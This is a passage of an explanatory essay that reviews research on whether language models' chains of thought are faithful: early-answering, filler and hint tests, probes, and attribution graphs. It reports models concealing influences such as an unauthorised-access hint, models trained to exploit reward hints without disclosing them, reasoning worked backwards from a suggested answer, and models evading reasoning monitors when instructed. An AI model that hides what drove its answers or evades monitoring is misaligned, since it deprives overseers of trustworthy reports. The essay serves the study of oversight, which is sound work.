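Suppose an experimenter runs the early-answering test on two tasks, each with 100 questions and four-sentence chains. These invented figures show how many answers match the one the model gave after its complete chain.

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, algebra | 40 | 45 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| Task B, easy science | 92 | 94 | 96 | 99 | 100 |

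The last column is 100 by definition. Lanham and colleagues summarise such a curve by the area over it (AOC), which is larger when the answer depends more on the text. Joining the points for task A with straight lines gives

$$\mathrm{AOC}_A = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0.40+0.45}{2} + \frac{0.45+0.60}{2} + \frac{0.60+0.90}{2} + \frac{0.90+1.00}{2}\right) \approx 0.34.$$

The same calculation gives 0.04 for task B. Real chains vary in length, so the researchers calculate an area for each length and weight it by the share of chains of that length.

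On task B, the model would have given the same answer to 92 of the 100 questions without writing anything. On task A, the number of answers that match the final ones rises from 60 to 90 when the third sentence is included. The curve would look the same whether that sentence contained the decisive calculation or merely stated the answer.

An area of 0.34 is also larger than it seems, because with five options random guesses would match the final answer about a fifth of the time. Even if the model guessed randomly until it reached the fourth sentence, the area would be only 0.7.

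A model that needs its whole chain for some questions and no chain for the rest could also produce the same average curve as a model that depends moderately on its chain for every question.

### What the tests found in 2023

Lanham and colleagues tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. Its chains were short, averaging four sentences.

| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
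|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
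| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks. On an easy science question, the model's written reasoning therefore usually made no difference to its answer.

A chain can also influence the answer without improving it. LogiQA has the second-largest area although the chain raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag the chain made the model less accurate. Whether a chain raises a benchmark score is therefore poor evidence of whether the model relies on its steps.

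The dots did not raise accuracy on any task, and long rows of them slightly lowered it on some. Paraphrasing made almost no difference. At least in this model, chains of thought seem to have raised accuracy through their content.

To compare models of different sizes with less computation, the researchers measured how often a model's answer with a complete chain differed from its answer with no chain. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from writing a chain.

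The researchers found a similar pattern in addition problems, whose difficulty they controlled by having the models add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Larger models depended less on their written steps, and each model depended less on them when the problem was easier.

Lanham and colleagues suggest that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model. Their measurements don't fully support this advice, because a smaller model's answers may depend more on its chain of thought even when the chain is a poor description of the model's computation. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent way to find out how the model reasoned.

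### Traces that continue after the answer is settled

Reasoning models write far more than four sentences, so there is more room for text that doesn't affect the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such text in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with 120 billion. They call reasoning performative if the model is already confident in its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out.

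They estimated what a model would answer at each point in its trace in three ways. The first was early answering, which they call forced answering. Second, they had a separate language model read the trace so far and identify which answer, if any, the text indicated. The third was a probe, a small statistical model they trained to predict the final answer from the large model's activations. Simple probes that used a single token did little better than chance, so they used one that combines information from the whole trace up to that point.

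On a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace. The model that read only the text caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between the rates at which the reader's accuracy and the probe's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier MMLU questions and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker for GPT-OSS, which seems to have written a fair amount of performative text even on hard questions.

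One of the MMLU questions asks what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave the eventual answer a probability of over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's estimate stayed the same. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted the answer that was correct for an older version. After the model wrote about the difference between the versions, both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

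In about two fifths of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, as in the first example, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. Even these traces contained some reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking, though less than half as many per step as the others. Boppana and colleagues interpret such passages as mostly genuine signs of uncertainty. However, they found that shifts in the probe's prediction did not consistently come before or after changes of mind in the text.

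They also compared R1 with smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe predicted the model's MMLU answers at near chance at the start of the trace and did much better only in the second half. This fits the pattern found in chat models in 2023.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model has finished deciding. Forced answering provides stronger evidence of a decision because the model itself gives the answer, but the later text may still serve as a check. Similarly, people who are sure of a sum sometimes go over it again. They usually find nothing wrong, but the check would have mattered if they had made a mistake.

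The researchers' early-stopping experiments suggest how often this happens. When they cut off DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% on MMLU, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. Most of the later text had no effect on the result, though some apparently did.

### The case that some problems need written steps

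The strongest argument that the answer depends on the written steps is that a transformer has a limited number of layers. Suppose there are fifty numbered boxes, each containing the number of the next box to open. The obvious method is to open them one at a time. A model that answers immediately has to follow the whole sequence in one pass through its layers, while a model that writes down each number can use a new pass for each box.

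The theoretical limit that Pan and colleagues report comes from Merrill and Sabharwal (2024). It covers problems such as graph connectivity, which is deciding whether a path joins two points in a network. The proof relies on a conjecture in complexity theory that most specialists accept.

Experiments on models' internal layers have found something like the predicted bottleneck. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model can first identify France and then use it to find Paris. Biran and colleagues, whose work Pan and colleagues review, found that early layers tend to identify the linking item, here France, and later layers use it. Many errors occur because the model identifies the link too late, when few layers remain for the next step. They corrected some of these errors by back-patching, which means feeding activations from a later layer back into an earlier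 one. When a model writes "France", its early layers get much the same information from the text.

There is also evidence that models use the steps they have written. Another study in the same review found "iteration heads", components that take information from an earlier step to produce the next one. In counting, for example, such a component uses "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5".

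Korbak and colleagues base part of their case for monitoring on this bottleneck. Their argument works best for long tasks, where an undetected plan could also do the most damage. They still consider the opportunity to monitor fragile and expect some misbehaviour to go unnoticed.

The mathematical results do not establish the limit for a particular model and question, because they concern problems that can grow indefinitely, whereas an exam question has a fixed size. Pan and colleagues also report a proof that a transformer with enough layers can carry out a given number of written steps internally. A problem that takes a person many steps may take a network only a few. For instance, a network could add sixteen numbers in four rounds by adding eight pairs at the same time, then four pairs of the results, and so on.

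Some networks can also use memory to connect the first item in a question directly to the final answer, skipping the link between them. In one experiment that Pan and colleagues describe, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed such shortcuts. So part of what looks like silent multi-step reasoning is recall. This supports the view that written steps matter on unfamiliar problems, but a familiar problem may not need them even if it looks complicated.

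### Dots and traces from the wrong problem

Unlike the model Lanham and colleagues tested, some later models solved complex problems after writing only dots. This shows that useful computation can take place behind text that contains no reasoning. The result is consistent with the argument from layers, because a dot is the same token whatever the model has computed, so it cannot carry a result from a late layer back to an early one. Writing dots therefore lets the network do more computation in parallel but does not increase the number of steps it can do in sequence.

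A more surprising result comes from training models on traces that belong to other problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, or 21, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in a marsh. The question is how many organs the salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. A correct trace first adds 21 glands and 18 ilea to get 16 organs per manatee, then multiplies 16 by 21 manatees to get 14.

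Because a program generated the problem, another program can check every step of a solution. It checks that the trace defines each quantity before using it, takes the right inputs, calculates correctly and ends with the quantity in the question. The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on the same kinds of problem, with up to 15 operations, but varied the traces. One group learned from correct traces and another from traces taken from unrelated problems. A third learned to give only the answer. A fourth learned from traces in which the words of the first part were shuffled and the rest was left intact.

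| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |

The model trained on swapped traces answered 82% of problems in the training range correctly, although every trace it wrote was about some other problem. The model trained without traces did better, at 87.6%, so the swapped traces did not help and may have lowered accuracy. The 82% figure alone therefore does not show that the content of a trace hardly matters.

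The high average also comes from short problems. The swapped model solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. On problems longer than any in training, it did about as well as a program that always answers zero, which would be right about 15% of the time. The model trained on correct traces still solved 83.3% of problems with 20 operations. The experiment therefore fits the argument from layers rather well. Even a small network can do several steps internally, but relevant text makes a large difference when a problem needs many more.

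The results with shuffled traces show that an answer can depend heavily on a trace that explains nothing to a reader. With the first 30% of sentences shuffled, the model solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, even though none of its traces passed the checker. The model without traces solved 24.7%. The shuffled block still contains the names and numbers from the correct solution, so the model may retrieve intermediate results from text that no person could follow.

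Even for the model trained only on correct traces, the share of correct answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% on problems with 23. Just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no formal or arithmetic errors and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem.

Some of these failures may be less serious than they sound. In the manatee problem, for example, a model could add the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, to the number of ilea. Both numbers are 21, so the arithmetic and the answer are still right, but the checker rejects the step because it uses the wrong quantity.

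The model also wrote steps that the answer did not need. The question in an iGSM problem is normally about the last quantity in the calculation. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about an earlier quantity in the same problem, the model sometimes kept calculating towards the original one. In problems with 20 operations, the share of correct solutions that contained unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in a version with more irrelevant information it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Earlier researchers had taken the short solutions of such models as a sign of planning. This result suggests that the models had partly learned where in the calculation the requested quantity usually comes.

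Puduppully and colleagues draw narrower conclusions than their title might suggest. They did not measure whether the traces were faithful, and an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the network. They also warn against applying the figures directly to frontier models, because their models were small and learned from artificial problems. Their experiment also differs from the 2023 tests, in which Lanham and colleagues edited the text of a model that had already learned to reason in words. Training a model only on swapped traces rewards it for solving the problem without the text, so its success is weak evidence of how much an ordinary model relies on relevant steps.

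### Why an edited trace can mislead

The main objection to intervention tests is that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write itself, so the answer may change because the text is strange and not because information is missing. Lanham and colleagues raise this possibility for long rows of dots, which the model may never have seen in training. It is also unusual for a trace to stop mid-argument and be followed by a request for an answer. Boppana and colleagues suggest that this may be why forced answering did worse than the probe in their smaller models.

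The filler test has changed partly for this reason. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with a single set of three dots, because earlier work had found that repeated dots give less reliable measurements. Lanham and colleagues used filler to test whether extra tokens raised accuracy over a whole task. The 2025 paper instead scores each answer separately to judge whether its chain is faithful, counting the chain as faithful if the answer changes and unfaithful if it stays the same.

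Such a score is too strict when a model has more than one route to the answer. In the triangle example, the model might read the 13 from step 5 but also be able to recognise 5, 12 and 13 from its training. If an experimenter changes step 5 to 14, the model may use its memory instead and still answer 30. The step then looks irrelevant, although the model used it in the unedited run. Removing both the step and the memory would show that each had a role, but memories are hard to remove from a large network.

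Networks can reach an answer by several routes at once. Barez and colleagues describe an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Some of its internal components work like a lookup table for numbers of about that size, while others carry out the addition. This example doesn't establish whether either route would be enough alone, but it shows why an unchanged answer needn't mean the model ignored its text.

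An edit can also exaggerate the importance of a step, because the answer may depend on the altered step even though it did not depend on the original one. For example, a model that normally computes the hypotenuse without using the written value may adopt a false 14 just because it appears in the text.

A less artificial approach is to let the model write several continuations from the same point and compare where they lead. This gives text that the model could really have written, but Boppana and colleagues think it takes too much compute for very large models and long traces. Probes avoid editing, but they show only what information is present. The evidence is most convincing where the methods agree. On easy MMLU questions, for example, both the probe and forced answering recover the answer long before the text reveals it.

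### More capability without a trace

How much a model can do without writing out its steps depends on its design and training, so developers can change it. In late 2026, OpenAI compared its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the researchers found that newer models can increasingly solve complex problems without a detailed record of intermediate steps. They attribute the change partly to greater capability, but also to architecture, training methods and the wish to save computation. Inc. Russia gives no figures, so its account can't be used to estimate how fast this is changing.

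This result is consistent with the earlier findings on model size. Larger models in 2023 changed their answers less often after writing a chain, and the full DeepSeek-R1 reached its MMLU answers sooner than the smaller models trained on its output. It also means that results for one generation of models go out of date quickly. A problem that required written steps in 2023 may be solvable in a single forward pass three years later, in which case an observer would be reading steps the model no longer needs to reach its answer.

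The cost of running long traces encourages the same development. Earlier OpenAI research, summarised by Inc. Russia, found that a fairly small model with a long trace can sometimes match a more powerful one with a short trace. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but its long trace takes more time and computation, which matters to a company that handles millions of requests.

The LessWrong essay *astra is hard to monitor* points out that key evidence for Astra's alignment in its system card, OpenAI's published safety report on the model, comes from monitoring its reasoning traces. OpenAI reports that Astra-class models can evade such monitoring when instructed to, though perhaps mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. Its researchers recommend checking a model's actions, results and internal processes as well as its text.

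## Does the written reasoning disclose what influenced the answer?

An answer can depend both on the written steps and on something they omit. A model might take a suggested answer from the prompt, write an argument for it and then use that argument to reach its conclusion. Editing the argument would change the answer, so the chain would do well in an intervention test, but a reader would learn nothing about the suggestion. Researchers look for such omissions with hint tests, in which they plant a known influence.

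### The test and its arithmetic

The researchers first ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then pick a different option, add a hint that points to it and ask again. They keep only the runs in which the answer changed to the hinted option. Finally a judge, now usually another language model, reads the written reasoning from each of these runs and decides whether it mentions relying on the hint.

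*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) puts the resulting rate formally. Let h be the hinted option, aᵤ the answer without the hint, and aₕ the answer with it. The disclosure rate is

$$D = \frac{\text{number of runs with } a_u \neq h,\; a_h = h \text{ and an explanation that credits the hint}}{\text{number of runs with } a_u \neq h \text{ and } a_h = h}.$$

Suppose an experimenter asks a model 100 four-option questions, then asks them again with hints, each pointing to an option the model did not choose the first time. With the hints, 62 answers stay the same, 30 change to the hinted option and 8 change to another option. The hint appears as a reason for the answer in 9 of the 30 traces where the model switched to the hinted option, so the disclosure rate is 30%.

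Some of those 30 answers would have changed anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second run. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, who published the best-known hint tests in 2025, correct for this by assuming that chance switches spread evenly over the options. In the example, 8 answers moved to the two options that were neither the original nor the hinted one, which is 4 for each. About 4 of the 30 switches to the hinted option were therefore probably chance as well. If p is the share of answers that move to the hinted option, q the share that move elsewhere and n the number of options, then

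$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}, \qquad D_{\text{corrected}} = \min\left(\frac{D}{\alpha},\, 1\right).$$

Here α is about 0.87 and the corrected rate about 35%, the same as 9 out of 26.

Chance switches do not always spread evenly across the answers. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that a model may simply solve a question on the second attempt. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions without any hints. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. If the hint is the correct answer, all such switches look like effects of the hint. In the example, 12 switches of this kind instead of 4 would raise the rate to 9 out of 18, or 50%. A trace that doesn't mention an unused hint has left nothing out, so the uncorrected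 error makes models look less open than they are. Using hints that point to wrong answers largely avoids this error.

The rate also excludes every run in which the answer did not change. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and that many of these traces did not mention the cue either. These omissions are hard to interpret because the cue may have had no effect, or an effect too weak to change the answer.

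### From reordered options to reasoning models

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, described by Barez and colleagues, they ordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the new question, and accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%. The chains never mentioned the order of the options and contained reasons for whichever answer the model gave, even when it was wrong.

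Turpin and colleagues compared similar cases that differed in one biasing feature, which changed the answers but appeared in none of the chains. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this rules out the simplest picture, in which the question produces the chain and the chain produces the answer, because some influence must reach the answer without showing up in the text.

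Those models wrote chains because a prompt told them to. Chen, Benton and colleagues instead tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some of their hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or invented metadata that contained the answer. Others were meant to be more worrying. One was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the correct answer and a choice of whether to use it. According to Anthropic's summary, when the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%.

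These averages hide large differences. For the group of hints involving unauthorised access, Claude has the higher rate, at 41% against 19% for R1, which reverses their order in the averages. For potentially harmful prompts in general, the technology news site The Decoder gives 20% for Claude and 29% for R1. METR cites earlier Anthropic figures for Claude that range from 60% for a professor-type hint to 0% for one that looks like part of a grading program. When METR varied how it presented such hints, small details changed the rates, so a disclosure rate depends on the hint's wording as well as on the model.

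Traces that omitted the hints were on average substantially longer than those that disclosed them, so the models were not leaving the hints out to save space. The models also tended to disclose hints less often on harder questions. This is compatible with the argument that hard problems force a model to write its reasoning down, because a hint that contains the answer makes even a hard question easy.

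Anthropic also tested whether further reinforcement learning would increase disclosure. The researchers trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming, with rewards for correct results, expecting that a model that relied more on its trace would put more of its reasoning there. Disclosure at first rose by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, relative to its starting rate. It then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, even with much more training.

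In another experiment, researchers planted hints to wrong answers and rewarded the model for choosing those answers. It learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Anthropic gives the example of a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer, with a hint that points to fish. In its written reasoning, the model argues at length for fish and doesn't mention the hint. The training didn't reward disclosure, so the result is better evidence of what happens when rewards depend only on the answer than of how a model behaves without this training.

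### Twelve open models

The 2025 figures came from two models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested twelve open-weight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. The study used six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong option. One kind only moved that option to position A, and it changed so few answers that Young left it out of the main comparison. The other five changed 10,276 answers to the hinted option.

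With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B both have 32 billion parameters, but QwQ disclosed 56.3% of the hints and OLMo disclosed 81.0%. Young concludes that training matters more than size, but his data do not isolate the effect of training because the twelve models differ in many other respects.

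DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the first study and 74.8% in the second. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: his hints were more explicit, the version of R1 he reached through an online service may have changed, and his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. The wording of the hints could matter a great deal. The Anthropic prompt let the model decide whether to use the stolen answer, while Young's told the model to use it. That makes his hint close to an instruction, which a model will naturally discuss in its trace.

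Young counts every switch to the hinted option as an effect of the hint. This probably matters little for hints that change many answers. The weakest of the five hints, a claim that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, changed only 650 answers in 5,976 runs (about 11%) and had the lowest disclosure rate, 35.5%. If even a few percent of all answers change by chance, those changes make up a substantial share of the 650, and the true disclosure rate is higher.

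### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) uses three methods to judge disclosure in the same 10,276 cases. A search for characteristic phrases, such as "the professor suggested", gives a disclosure rate of 74.4%. A combined method, which accepts every case the search finds and passes the rest to a panel of three language models, gives 82.6%. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge gives 69.7%. The gap between methods depends heavily on the kind of hint.

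| Hint | Cases | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert professor believes the answer is X | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose X in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata list X as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Someone found X through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| The automatic grader expects X | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |

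The search detects any mention of the hint, while Sonnet was instructed to judge whether the trace depends on the hint to reach its answer. If a trace notes that a professor favours D and then argues for D from biology, the search counts it as disclosure, but Sonnet might well decide that the answer depends on the biology. With the professor hint, the combined method found disclosure and Sonnet did not in 883 cases, while the reverse was true in only 2.

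The two methods agreed on 56.5% of the professor cases. That is hardly better than chance, because a method that says yes to almost everything will agree with any other method about as often as the other one says yes. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance, it comes to

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.565 - 0.537}{1 - 0.537} \approx 0.06,$$

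where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

The choice of method also changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models with the combined method but seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. These figures, from the same cases, contradict the statement in *Lie to Me* that the relative rankings are stable across the two methods.

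Young had no human labels to settle which method is right, and it isn't clear that they would have settled it. A judge who sees only the text can check whether a trace mentions a professor, but has to infer from how the argument reads whether the model's answer depended on the professor. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against using human judgement this way, and a language model that sees only the text is no better informed. The change from 39% to 74.8% for R1 is therefore not evidence that anything improved.

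### The trace and the final answer

Most users see a reasoning model's final answer and perhaps a summary of its trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched traces and final answers separately for words related to the hint, in a slightly larger set of 10,506 cases.

| Where the hint's keywords appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and final answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
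| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

About a third of the final answers showed a sign of the hint, compared with almost nine tenths of the traces. Models differed widely. Keywords appeared in the trace but not in the final answer in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of the 819 final answers from GPT-OSS-120B contained a keyword.

The answer format explains many of the cases that Young describes as suppression. The prompt asked the models to select exactly one answer, and in most cases with a large gap the final answer was a single letter, which could not mention a professor. The keywords also include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a trace of several thousand tokens may contain by chance.

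Final answers that give reasons are more revealing. In one case, the hint pointed to the claim that diabetic patients are less likely to have mineral deposits on a urinary catheter. R1's trace included the point that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported a different option. Its final answer gave the hinted option and the reason that these patients produce more dilute urine with fewer minerals in it, which is not in the trace. In another case, the final answer from Step-3.5-Flash cited "the given information" but did not mention that the information came from unauthorised access. Young picked these examples from about sixty that he read, so they show that this happens but not how often.

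### Contradictions without a planted hint

Hints are artificial, and a model might respond to an odd remark about a professor differently from the way it responds to influences in ordinary use. In 2025 Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful chains of thought in responses to ordinary questions. They asked models to compare two things, then reversed the question. For example, they asked whether one river is longer than another, then whether the second is longer than the first. Sometimes a model said yes both times and gave a coherent argument for each answer.

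At most one of the two answers can be right. A single contradictory pair proves little, because the model may have recalled different lengths each time and based its answers on them. A lean towards the same word across many pairs is harder to explain this way. It suggests that something about the form of the question influenced the answer, and that the model then produced facts to fit it. Such responses were rare, but they could still matter to someone who has a model attempt a problem thousands of times and keeps the most convincing attempt.

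Arcuschin and colleagues also found faulty steps that did not lead to wrong answers. Barez and colleagues report that, on difficult problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, models sometimes made a nonsensical simplification and still wrote the correct solution, without acknowledging the gap. As with the hypotenuse that silently changes from 16 to 13, an attentive reader can tell from such an error that the written steps don't fully explain the answer, but has no such evidence when a model remembers an answer and writes a flawless derivation for it.

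### Two cases traced inside a model

Researchers have to look at a model's activations to catch an influence that a flawless derivation omits. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with attribution graphs, diagrams that estimate which of a model's internal features contributed to which others and to the output. Barez and colleagues discuss two of the Lindsey team's cases.

In the first case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a kind of lookup table with ordinary calculation. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught at school (add 6 and 9, write the 5 and carry the 1) and did not mention anything like a table. Barez and colleagues class this as a latent shortcut, and say that chains with such shortcuts are lossy rather than false. That seems generous here, since the model described a different procedure from the one the researchers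 found. But it gave this description in reply to a later question, so the case is evidence about how a model describes itself, and only indirectly about chains that a model writes before it answers.

In the second case, the chain of thought came before the answer. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote a multi-step derivation in which a cosine of 0.8 led to a final answer of 4. The attribution graph indicated that the suggested 4 had helped to produce the 0.8. The model had worked backwards from 4 to the intermediate value it needed, then presented the steps in the usual order.

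This chain could do well in an intervention test. Changing the 0.8 to 0.6 might change the final answer, because the last step may use the written value. The text would then affect the answer but still misrepresent where the answer came from. Two examples cannot show how often this happens.

### Why a network can leave things out

A chain of thought is written one word at a time and usually follows one line of argument, but the network performs many computations in parallel to produce each word. A hint stays in the prompt, so the model can draw on it every time it produces a token. A remark about a professor might make the model slightly more likely to recall a fact that favours D, then to write "however" after an argument for B, then to call the case for D stronger. There may be no single point at which the hint determines the answer, and so no natural place in the text to report it.

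In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava call a chain a lossy compression of a distributed computation. A complete account of 36 + 59 would have to describe both routes and how they combine. Ordinary text contains few such accounts and many examples of carrying the 1, so a model trained on it will tend to describe carrying instead.

They also looked for traces of the hint inside Llama-3.2-3B when the written reasoning didn't mention it. They used the logit lens, which shows which words would be most likely if the model produced its output from a middle layer's activations. In chains that contained neither "Stanford" nor "professor", words related to the hint appeared near the word "answer", after expressions such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. This fits the idea that the hint's influence is spread over many points. But the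 researchers searched for positions where such words appeared, so the result does not show how common they are or whether they had any effect.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They first repeated the usual test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the chains omitted the hint that had changed the answer, for every kind of hint and every dataset. They then used other methods to examine the chains that omitted the hint.

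When they replaced the chain with three dots, the answer changed often enough that at least 20% of the silent chains counted as faithful in many settings, and up to 60% did in one. In another test, they trained a model to forget a single step and checked whether its direct answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains on which they could run this test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Such results show that a chain affected the answer, but not that a reader could learn from it what had influenced the answer.

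Second, they argue that a model might disclose the hint if it had more opportunities. They sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that, among k responses that followed the hint, at least one would mention it. With the professor hint and k = 16, this chance was almost 90% for gemma-3-4b but below 50% for the other two models. For hints given as metadata or as black squares marking the suggested option, more samples hardly raised the chance.

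The 90% is less impressive than it sounds. If a model mentions a hint in only one response out of ten, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentions it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the steady rise with k counts against the view that the model mentions the hint only occasionally and by chance, but any rate between 0 and 1 produces such a rise. A rate close to 0 produces an almost flat line, which could explain the metadata and the black squares. The judge was also inaccurate. They report that only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and that it found only 31% of those that did. Sampling more responses makes it more likely that the judge wrongly marks at least one. They repeated the first two tests on chains without any of the hint's words and got the same results, but this check does not cover the sampling.

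The third argument is the strongest. Let x be the question without the hint and xₕ the question with it, let c and cₕ be the chains that the model writes for each, and let p(·) be the probability it then gives to the hinted option. Averaged over questions, the effects are

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter adds the hint but keeps the chain that the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter leaves the hint out but inserts the chain that the model wrote with it. Suppose the probability of the hinted option starts at 10%, rises to 25% when only the hint changes, and rises to 40% when only the chain changes. The direct effect is then 15 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30.

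With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, although none of the chains mentioned the professor. The effect of metadata containing the answer was mainly direct, while the effect of the black squares came mainly through the chain. For Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, chains influenced by the metadata made the hinted answer less likely.

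So the hint often affects the answer through a silent chain, by changing what the model writes. This refutes the claim that such chains merely justify a decision already made. But a reader who wants to know why the model chose D sees only an argument that contributed to the choice, and cannot tell that the model would not have made that argument without the professor's hint. The trigonometry case has the same structure, and few people would call that derivation an honest account.

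Whether a chain that omits an influence is unfaithful or only incomplete depends partly on definitions. Barez and colleagues count completeness among their criteria for faithfulness, so they consider a chain unfaithful if it omits a decisive influence. They accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but consider any notable degree of unfaithfulness dangerous. Zaman and Srivastava maintain that missing words alone do not prove a chain false, which seems right, though they do not claim that all chains are faithful. A trace containing "the biology favours D" may be true but incomplete, while a trace that gives a cosine as 0.8 because the answer has to be 4 is false.

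### Clues that take some working out

METR argues that the hints in the usual tests are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything, so there is no strong reason to expect them in the trace. METR therefore wrote clues that take some work to use. In one, a note attached to a code change gives the expected answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002, so the model has to count the characters and add.

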